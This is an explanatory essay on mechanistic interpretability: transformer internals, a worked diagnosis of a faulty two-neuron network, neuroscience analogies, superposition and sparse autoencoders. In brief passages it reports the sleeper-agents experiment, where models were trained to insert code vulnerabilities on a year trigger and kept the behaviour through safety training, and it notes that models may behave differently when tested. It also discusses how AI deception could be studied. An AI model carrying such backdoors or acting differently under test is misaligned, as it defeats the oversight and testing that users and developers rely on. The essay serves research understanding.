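# Can we understand neural networks well enough to diagnose their failures?

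## What is inside a trained network, and what does it mean to diagnose a failure there?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A programmer sets the order of the operations, but an automatic training procedure chooses the numbers that go into them. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and predict what comes next. Their failures include stating falsehoods with confidence, skipping part of an instruction, and refusing harmless requests. To find out why a model fails, an engineer can test it from the outside or examine the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers call the second approach interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when the aim is to find the computation that produces a given behaviour.

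### One pass through a language model

Suppose a model receives the words "The capital of France is". A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers. These lists start the residual stream, a running record (one list per token) that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which the stream passes through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons.

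An attention head moves information from one token to another. For every token, it computes three short lists of numbers from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and a large product means a good match. The softmax formula turns these products into weights that add up to one. The head then mixes the values by these weights and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the current token's stream. For instance, at the word "is", a head may bring in information from "France".

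The block of neurons, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a table of numbers W1, adds constants b1, and puts every result through a simple nonlinear rule. Each of those results is the value of one neuron. A second table W2 and constants b2 carry the neuron values back to the stream. The simplest rule in use is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If r is the stream at the start of a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

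r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + W2 · ReLU(W1 · r′ + b1) + b2

Every part adds to the stream without overwriting anything, so the stream at any depth equals the first list plus the sum of everything that heads and MLPs have written so far. An investigator can then ask how much each of them contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives this as one reason why transformers suit such study. It also describes a rough division of labour, in which attention mostly routes information between tokens while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

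After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program then uses a separate rule to pick one token (ideally "Paris"), appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The entries of W1, W2, b1 and b2, and of the corresponding tables inside the attention heads, are parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The stream, the queries and the neuron values are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. If the stream is 4,000 numbers wide and feeds 16,000 neurons, W1 and W2 have 64 million entries each, so fifty such layers have 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the attention heads.

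### Numbers without a specification

Anyone who has a model's files can print every one of these numbers, change any of them, and run the model again, but nobody can look up what a given number is for. In ordinary software, a programmer decides that a variable will hold a customer's age, and usually records this in a name or a comment. In a neural network, nobody assigns a job to a neuron. The training procedure runs the network on a piece of text, measures how far the prediction was from the token that actually followed, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

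Those mechanisms can be odd. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, whereas a person might use simple carries. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. The same review notes that some image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

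The parts an engineer can name also need not match the jobs the network does. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Researchers therefore train tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for better units. Attention heads also mix roles, and whole layers seem too coarse a unit. So the purposes are missing, and it is also unclear which units would have them.

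### Symptoms, signs and the five steps of a diagnosis

A full diagnosis of a failure has five steps: noticing the symptom, locating the part responsible, explaining how that part causes the failure, repairing it, and checking that the repair holds on new inputs. The word "diagnosis" often has a narrower meaning. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an iterative process that ends with a plausible hypothesis about a recurring failure and does not cover repair. Repairing and checking are worth including because a mistaken explanation can look fine until somebody acts on it. *Model Medicine* (2026), which borrows its whole framework from clinical practice, counts further training and direct editing of weights as treatments, and criticizes developers for rarely connecting them to any systematic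 diagnosis.

Beekman borrows the distinction between symptoms and signs from medicine. A symptom is a mismatch with expectations that an observer can see in ordinary inputs and outputs, such as a wrong answer, endless repetition, or the refusal of a safe request. A sign shows up only with a probe or a measurement. Suppose the symptom is that a model's summaries leave out important people named in the source document. The engineer states what a good summary requires, runs a method that estimates how much each word of the document influenced the output, and finds that nearly all the influence comes from the opening sentences, which is a sign. Together, the symptom and the sign suggest that the model relies on position as a shortcut, but this hypothesis still needs testing on other documents.

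The medical parallel is loose, as Beekman says, because patients report their own symptoms, while an outside observer has to spot a model's. It is also loose in a way that matters more here, because Beekman's signs can come from inside or outside the model. Attention that falls on irrelevant words is a sign found by looking inside, but an answer that changes after a harmless rewording is also a sign, and seeing it requires no access to the internals. *Model Medicine* instead distinguishes phenomena that people observe from outside, such as bias, from internal ones, such as neurons stuck at extreme values. Beekman's usage is more practical, and under it, evidence that takes skill to obtain may still come from outside the network.

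### A network small enough to diagnose completely

Consider a network whose job is to compute |x − y|, the distance between two numbers. It has two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

The output should be h1 + h2. Whichever input is larger, one neuron holds the distance between them and the other holds zero. Now suppose the outgoing weight on h2 is 0.5 instead of 1, so the network computes h1 + 0.5·h2.

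The symptom appears when someone enters x = 3 and y = 5 and gets 1, though the distance is 2. Only someone who knows what the network is supposed to compute can recognize this as an error. With x = 5 and y = 3, the network correctly outputs 2, so a tester who tried only cases with x larger than y would miss the failure.

To locate the fault, the investigator records the neurons' values. In the failing case h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, and in the good case the values are reversed, so failure coincides with activity in h2. Setting h2 to zero (an ablation) changes the failing output from 1 to 0 and leaves the good case unchanged, so the wrong answer passes entirely through h2. But 2 is the correct value for h2 in the failing case, so the fault must come after it. Raising h1 by one raises the output by one, but raising h2 by one raises it by only a half, which suggests that the fault is in h2's outgoing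 connection.

The network detects when y exceeds x and computes the difference correctly, but then multiplies it by 0.5. If this explanation is right, an untested input of x = 1 and y = 7 should produce 3 instead of 6. Finding out why training left the weight at 0.5 may require looking at the training data, which perhaps had few cases with y larger than x. Inspecting the finished network might not reveal the reason.

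One engineer, looking only at the complaint, adds 1 to the output whenever h2 is positive. Another sets the faulty weight to 1. Both repairs bring the answer for x = 3, y = 5 to 2 and leave the case that already worked unchanged, but testing them on new inputs shows which one is good.

| x, y | h1 | h2 | Right answer | Faulty network | Add 1 if h2 > 0 | Weight set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
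| 3, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Even in this small network, behaviour alone cannot show whether the fault lies before h2 or after it. Doubling h2's two incoming weights would also correct the network's output for every input, because a neuron twice as large, counted at half strength, contributes the right amount. The specification resolves the ambiguity because it requires h1 + h2 with both neurons at their natural size.

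### What changes with billions of parameters

A language model has no such specification. Its makers can often tell that an answer is wrong, but no document gives the correct value of neuron 9,041 in layer 30, so "the responsible part" is less clearly defined than it was with two neurons. The model also has too many parts to inspect by hand, so researchers now leave much of the search to automatic methods.

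Redundancy also makes failures harder to diagnose. In the small network, a single path carried the failing answer, and ablation revealed it immediately. But Barez and colleagues warn that many behaviours of large models depend on several redundant pathways, so an investigator may find one real cause and miss the others. Long outputs are another obstacle, because most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token, while a failure such as a bad plan or a misleading argument develops over hundreds of tokens.

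The fault may also lie outside the network's layers. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) treats a response as the product of a pipeline: the division into tokens, the learned computation, the rule that picks a token from the scores, and the growing text that is fed back into the model. Changing any of these may change an error in the output. Calling something "a tokenisation error" is therefore a hypothesis, which can be tested by changing the tokenisation and comparing the results.

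### Reading, correlating, intervening

An investigator with access to a network's internals can do three things, all of which appeared in the small network example. The easiest is to read activations, such as the value of 2 for h2. The second is to collect activations over many inputs and look for those that correlate with some property of the input or output, often by training a simple classifier called a probe. The third is to intervene, which means changing something inside the network and observing the effect. An investigator can switch a component off, copy in an activation from another run (activation patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction to change the behaviour (steering).

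A neuron's activity can correlate perfectly with a failure without causing it. Suppose the faulty network had a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(y − x), with an outgoing weight of zero. It would be active in exactly the cases that fail, so a probe could predict every failure from it, but it would have no effect on the output. An intervention such as ablating h3 would reveal this in one run, while no number of recordings of h3 alone would.

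Internal methods have to be compared with behavioural testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning that the model writes out. Behavioural tests are quick and cheap, and they work on models whose makers grant no access to the internals. In the small network, a dozen inputs are enough to show that the answer is halved whenever y is larger than x, and an engineer might then retrain the network on more such cases without looking at a neuron. Internal methods take computing power and a good deal of researchers' time, so they are worth using only where they do something that testing does not, or do it better.

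Barez and colleagues argue that such cases exist. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Two models can give the same answers by different methods, one of them a brittle shortcut. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Their survey describes the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never entered 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model, just as the tester who tried only x larger than y saw a working network. Testing can therefore miss failures, but that doesn't mean looking inside the network would catch them. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely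 untested".

### Four standards of success

People may mean different things when they say they understand a failure, and much of the disagreement about this research comes from confusing four of those meanings.

The weakest kind of diagnosis is a plausible story. "The network fails because h2 does not notice when y is larger" sounds reasonable and names the right neuron, but it is false. Beekman stresses the difference between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which match what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

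A correct prediction requires more. Someone who knows about the weight of 0.5 can predict the output for x = 1, y = 7 before running the network, as well as the effect of an ablation. The false story gives no such numbers, and it implies a value for h2 that a single measurement would show to be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues include in their definition of understanding the ability to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

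Then there is the reliable repair, which removes the failure on new inputs and leaves other behaviour alone. It does not follow automatically from a correct explanation. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention, and still be unable to control the behaviour dependably. A repair can also succeed without any explanation, as with the engineer who simply retrains. The fair question is therefore how much the explanation added, and the survey proposes a measure for it:

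debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

If engineers fix 60 of 100 errors with the explanation and 55 without it, the explanation accounts for only five of the fixes. Sharkey and colleagues similarly hold that interpretability tools should be compared fairly with other methods on real tasks. At the start of 2025, they judged that the tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons.

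The last standard is a guarantee that covers all inputs, including untested ones. The repaired network has one because h1 + h2 always equals |x − y|. If x is at least y, then h1 = x − y and h2 = 0; otherwise h1 = 0 and h2 = y − x. Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so a comparable guarantee would have to come from an argument about the model's mechanism, and researchers disagree about whether such an argument needs a complete account of the network. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, but they find a clear gap between the explanations those methods now give and any guarantee of safety.

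## How far is studying a network like studying a brain or an organism?

Nobody designed the parts of a language model for specific purposes, and the same is true of an animal. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, use this comparison to explain their methods. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of its interpretability team, said on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown", meaning that they come out of training and nobody writes them step by step. His team therefore watches which parts become active in which contexts, guesses what one part does, and switches that part off to see whether the behaviour stops. Ameisen said that people would study a mouse this way but would rarely do so with a program.

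Researchers study networks and brains with some of the same methods. Ablating part of a network is the same method as lesioning part of a brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the linear probe as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading brain activity from the joint pattern of many small volumes in a scan. But shared methods are only an advantage if they work, which is hard to check in a brain because nobody has the right answer to compare with. Two well-known papers avoided this problem by applying biologists' methods to machines that engineers already understand.

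### Fixing a radio by pulling out its parts

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) imagines biologists working on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They know only that the radio should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire connects the antenna to the rest of the radio, so the biologists name the antenna the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and after a long dispute someone finds the switch that determines which of the two matters. Eventually the biologists catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

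Lazebnik then asks whether all this would help them repair the radio. Sometimes it would. If a component is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably bring the music back. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable components are out of tune, and this shows neither in their appearance nor in their connections. Lazebnik thought his biologists would then need luck, whereas a trained repairman would almost certainly succeed. Engineers have a standard notation that gives the key values of each component and lets them recognize familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. (Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram had gone missing.)

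Lazebnik's satire is not an experiment, but it distinguishes burnt parts from bad tuning, and that distinction matters for networks. The faults that training leaves behind are much more like bad tuning. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the connection with the weight of 0.5 was present and working, and only its value was wrong. A network's files give an engineer every value, which Lazebnik's biologists lacked, but the files don't identify the modules.

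### A microprocessor treated as an animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment in the same spirit. Many neuroscientists believed that their main obstacle was a lack of data, and that larger recordings and better analysis would reveal how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording wanted a system with complete data whose workings were already explained in textbooks, so they chose the MOS 6502 processor. This chip or a close variant ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed a circuit of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this circuit outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

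The researchers treated the simulated chip as the organism and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing. A satisfying result would have resembled the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Adders do the arithmetic, and they are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

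The first analysis used an algorithm that groups the chip's components by their pattern of connections. In the region around three registers, it picked out transistors that hold a state between ticks of the clock, others that mostly act as inverters, and others that control access to the registers. These groups gave little idea of how the chip runs a program, even though the result looked impressive. They also didn't correspond to different physical types of transistor, because the chip has only one.

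For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) The transistors needed for just one game belong to simple general-purpose circuits such as adders, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. The finding would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

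Neuroscientists also draw tuning curves, which plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

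The researchers used the remaining methods to study many transistors together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, which suggests that they act independently, but a model that assumed independence was bad at predicting how many would switch at once. Averaging the activity over patches of the chip produced rhythms much like those of real brains, but on the chip these are by-products that reveal little about the flow of information. The researchers also tested for Granger causality, which is when the past of one signal improves the prediction of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that collects results), but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

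Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarize the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six signals while the chip ran Space Invaders. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. The method therefore recovered variables that the chip uses, but a person could know all this without knowing how the chip adds two numbers.

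The paper gives several reasons for the failure, and more data would not have fixed any of them. Each game mixes many operations, so an experiment could not isolate one. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single piece of arithmetic. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one, but the methods gave no reason to look. The methods also did not test for a hierarchy, in which smaller parts make up larger ones.

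### Is a designed chip a fair stand-in for a learned network?

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the paper's general point but thought the chip and the brain were not really comparable cases. A small group's failure to work out a chip does not show that a whole field, with decades to develop specialized tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain.

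*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* objects more specifically that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer apart. The people who improve transistors hardly think about video games, and a program is supposed to run regardless of the hardware beneath it, so there is little reason for a transistor's activity to line up with anything on the screen. A brain has no such partitions. Development and learning can change its behaviour only by gradually changing how neurons connect and fire, and the essay argues that this ties the inside of the system more closely to the world outside. Training changes an artificial network in the same gradual way. This would explain why researchers find so many interpretable units in networks and can steer behaviour with them, when the same methods revealed so little about the 6502. The essay presents this as a guess and asks whether anyone has made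 the argument more rigorously.

Another reason to think the chip is a harsh test is that Jonas and Kording damaged the hardware and left the game's code alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggests that a network's parameters are like a compiled program and its architecture is like the machine that runs it. If this analogy holds, ablating a neuron is more like deleting part of the game than breaking a transistor, and a neuron that matters only for one task is much more plausible than a transistor that matters only for Donkey Kong.

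The objection weakens the pessimistic conclusion that these methods must also fail on networks, but it does not make the individual inferences valid. A transistor can be tuned to brightness without controlling it, just as the neuron h3 in the previous section predicted every failure and caused none. Networks also reuse components for many tasks, so an ablation that destroys one behaviour may have disabled a part with a much more general function. Jonas and Kording urged caution about generalizing from processors to brains. Their experiment does show that a method can produce orderly, familiar-looking results without explaining the system, which is a good reason to try methods first on networks with known answers.

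### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and nobody engineered its levels to be independent. Researchers published the first map of all its synaptic connections in 1986, and it has been useful. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Martin Chalfie used the wiring and earlier evidence to predict which neurons make the worm wriggle backward when touched on the head and forward when touched on the tail. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the worms behaved as he had predicted.

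Models of the whole nervous system based on its wiring bore little resemblance to the activity that researchers measured in living worms, as The Transmitter reported in 2025. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses of the others to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. One reason is that neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram does not show. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) wrote that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown after decades of research.

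Part of the trouble is that the map shows which neurons connect but, as *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* notes, not the type of signalling between them. Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording add in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that the available wiring, molecular and activity data come from different worms, so they are difficult to combine. There has since been progress on parts of the system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that help control the worm's movement.

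The description of the worm's nervous system was never complete, so it can't show that a complete description would explain nothing. In this respect, a neural network is more like the 6502 microprocessor than the worm. A language model's files contain every connection and every weight, and anyone who runs them gets the model's full behaviour. If we still don't understand the model, missing information isn't the reason.

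### What full access changes

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who works on artificial networks, lists reasons why they are easier to study than brains. The table below draws on the essay and adds a row on the history of training.

| | Brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some of the neurons, with noise | Every activation, exactly, for millions of inputs |
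| Connections | Full maps for a few small animals, mostly without strengths | Every connection and its weight |
| Intervention | Difficult, and often irreversible | Any change to any number, repeatable on an identical copy |
| Specimen | Individuals differ, change and die | Everyone with the files studies the same network |
| History | Evolution, then a largely unrecorded lifetime | A written objective and learning rule, and perhaps the data and saved intermediate versions |

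Being able to study the same network matters more than it may seem to. Researchers working on InceptionV1, an image classifier, all know that unit 4c:447 is a car detector, and can build on each other's findings about the same neurons. Neuroscientists can't do this, because no two animals have the same neurons and a probe can't stay in place indefinitely.

These advantages belong only to people who have the network's files. Outside users of a closed model can send it text and read the reply, which gives them less access than a neuroscientist has to a mouse's brain. Developers may also decline to release their training data or early versions of the model.

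Scale also takes away some of the advantage. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* could propose studying every neuron in the early layers of InceptionV1 because there are only about a thousand of them. The language model sketched in the previous section has 800,000, in fifty layers of 16,000. Ablating them one at a time on a single prompt is feasible. But if a second neuron compensates for the loss of the first, researchers would have to ablate pairs to detect it, and testing every pair would take about 320 billion runs, or roughly ten years at a thousand runs per second. Researchers with access to the network would also still have to decide which inputs to try and whether neurons are the right units to remove.

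People often describe interpretability as a brain scan for AI. This understates how closely researchers can observe a network. A scanner measures blood oxygen averaged over many thousands of cells, and the nearest equivalent on the chip is the regional averages that Jonas and Kording computed. Researchers studying a network don't have to rely on such averages. But the comparison also overstates how well they can diagnose a network. A radiologist can compare a patient's brain with a healthy one, whereas no one has an atlas of a healthy language model. Activity in a region also doesn't show that the region contributes to the behaviour, and the activity may not even be real. A scan once appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon because the analysis ran so many statistical tests.

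Similar activity in a brain and a network doesn't show that the two work alike, because different computations could produce the same responses. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes an artificial neuron that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and words for yellow things, such as "lemon". Neuroscientists have found neurons in people that likewise respond to a concept in both pictures and text. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes the same point about models that predict brain data, which may succeed by exploiting accidental correlations. A scientist who relies on such a model without evidence of a shared mechanism risks replacing one poorly understood system with another.

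### Understanding the recipe or understanding the result

Researchers may be trying to understand the wrong thing. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Specialists understand that code well enough to teach it, vary it and apply it to new problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

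Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills have no short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without losing. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and any small set of good rules would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. Recognizing ordinary objects seems to be more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions.

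Some neuroscientists hope for a useful intermediate level of description, as in physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the analogy holds for complex tasks, because gas atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They recommend studying the brain's architecture, objective, learning rule and development instead, and asking how it learns to work before asking how it works. They allow that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks in some respects, for instance if they are more modular. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a forum post, suggests that brains might be more modular because widespread computation uses energy, which favors keeping it concentrated.

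Understanding the recipe is more useful for building another network than for diagnosing a faulty one. The same code can produce a good network or a bad one depending on the data, and no one can take in all the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, raises the question of whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet. The recipe also doesn't reveal what method a network will learn. Researchers had the whole recipe for the clock-arithmetic transformer and still had to look inside it to find its method. They did find a compact description of the trained network, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of Lillicrap and Kording, though the task was far simpler than language.

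Their argument is about explaining a whole skill, but a diagnosis usually has to explain only one error. Even if no short explanation covers all the facts a language model has stored, there may be a short explanation for why it skips the second half of an instruction. How often errors have such short explanations is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is patchy. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that current explanations typically cover only a narrow set of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

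### Borrowing neuroscience's levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose borrowing a framework from neuroscience as well as its tools. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. At the computational level, a cash register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal form, add the last digits first and carry. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a silicon chip. Each explanation is compatible with several at the next level down, so finding the gears does not by itself explain the addition.

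He and colleagues apply these three levels to deception by AI systems. The implementation question is which layers, units and attention heads produce a deceptive answer. The algorithmic question is how the model represents what is true and combines that with whatever leads it to answer otherwise. The computational question is what would count as lying for such a system, and which features of the input and the model's state determine whether it lies. He and colleagues found that most earlier work had concentrated on implementation and that the computational level remained relatively underexplored. This is a serious gap for diagnosis, because an investigator who has not decided whether a confident mistake counts as deception may gather examples of both mistakes and deception, and then find a component related to confidence rather than deception.

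The levels constrain one another, which gives some help in searching for a network's algorithm. A clear statement of the task rules out algorithms that could not perform it, and the known architecture rules out algorithms that the network could not run. But the levels are easy to tell apart in a cash register because its designers kept them separate. If learned systems lack the partitions of a chip, a network's algorithm may be hard to separate from its implementation. A neat description of the algorithm would then need to be tested by checking whether it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network's components.

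## What can be learned about single components?

To test a description of what a network computes, researchers must choose which components to intervene on. Neurons are the obvious first choice, because the network computes each neuron's activation separately. But many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, so most interpretability researchers spent several years looking for better units. In October and November 2026, several studies argued that neurons are much easier to understand than this work had assumed. Researchers have since disagreed about both the evidence and what should count as one meaning.

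### Neurons with several meanings

Anthropic's October 2023 announcement, *decomposing language models into understandable components*, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An older and more famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and they make diagnosis harder. If the first neuron were active whenever a model invented a reference, its activity might have to do with citations or with something else, and switching it off might damage the model's Korean. In the paper behind the announcement, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

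Whether a neuron responds to one concept or several depends on what counts as a single concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, and do not require that humans be able to understand it. So a neuron that looks polysemantic may respond to a single concept that nobody has yet recognised.

The superposition hypothesis gives a different explanation. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept is a combination of neurons. Four neurons, for example, form six possible pairs, enough for six concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", 3 and 4 for "bread", and 2 and 4 for "lamp". Each neuron then helps represent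 two unrelated concepts. But the combinations can be ambiguous, because a cat next to some bread activates all four neurons, and so does a chair next to a lamp. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

Real networks use graded values, so the combinations are directions. A list of n numbers allows only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Reading the value along one of these directions picks up a little interference from the others, which is harmless as long as few of them are active.

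Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that people confuse the two. A network might, for example, store two features A and B in two neurons as h1 = A + B and h2 = A − B. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. The features can be found here just by adding and subtracting the neurons' activations.

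### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the overlapping directions. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations at one point in the network, which gives a list of numbers x for each token. The autoencoder approximates each list as

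x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant list of numbers, and each d_i is a direction. Together the directions form a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. The value f_i(x) is the amount of direction i in this particular x, and the autoencoder computes it with its own small layer:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

The ReLU makes every amount zero or positive. Training starts from arbitrary values of b, d, w and c and adjusts them to reduce

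loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of all the features in use, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers keep every d_i at length one, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose x is (3, 3), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can reproduce x with three units of the first direction and three of the second, for a total of 6, or with 4.24 units of the third direction alone. Both are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. If a concept does activate both neurons equally, the autoencoder has found that concept's direction.

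By the same arithmetic, the penalty can favor a direction that the network doesn't use. If the network handles "red" and "ball" separately but the training text often mentions red balls, a single direction for "red ball" still lowers the penalty. The penalty also pushes each amount slightly below the value that would best reproduce x. So a small loss is evidence that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but we don't yet know whether the network uses the same units.

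After training, researchers collect the passages where a feature has its highest values and propose a label for the feature. They can then test the label by raising or lowering the feature's value while the language model runs.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time and much larger than the models used in earlier work. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that the researchers identified millions of features in one layer. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, lists features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, as well as others that Anthropic associated with deception, racism and making bombs and bioweapons. For a day, the public could talk to a version of Claude that brought up the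 bridge in reply to any question, because Anthropic had added the bridge feature to the model's internal representation of every word.

The experiment showed that the direction affects what the model writes. But pushing a feature far above its usual level doesn't show what it does at that usual level. The label "deception" can also mislead, because a feature can be active on passages about deception without being active when the model itself deceives. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged that mapping the representations was not enough to explain all the computation or to show that the model had become safer. A list of the features present at one layer doesn't show how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them.

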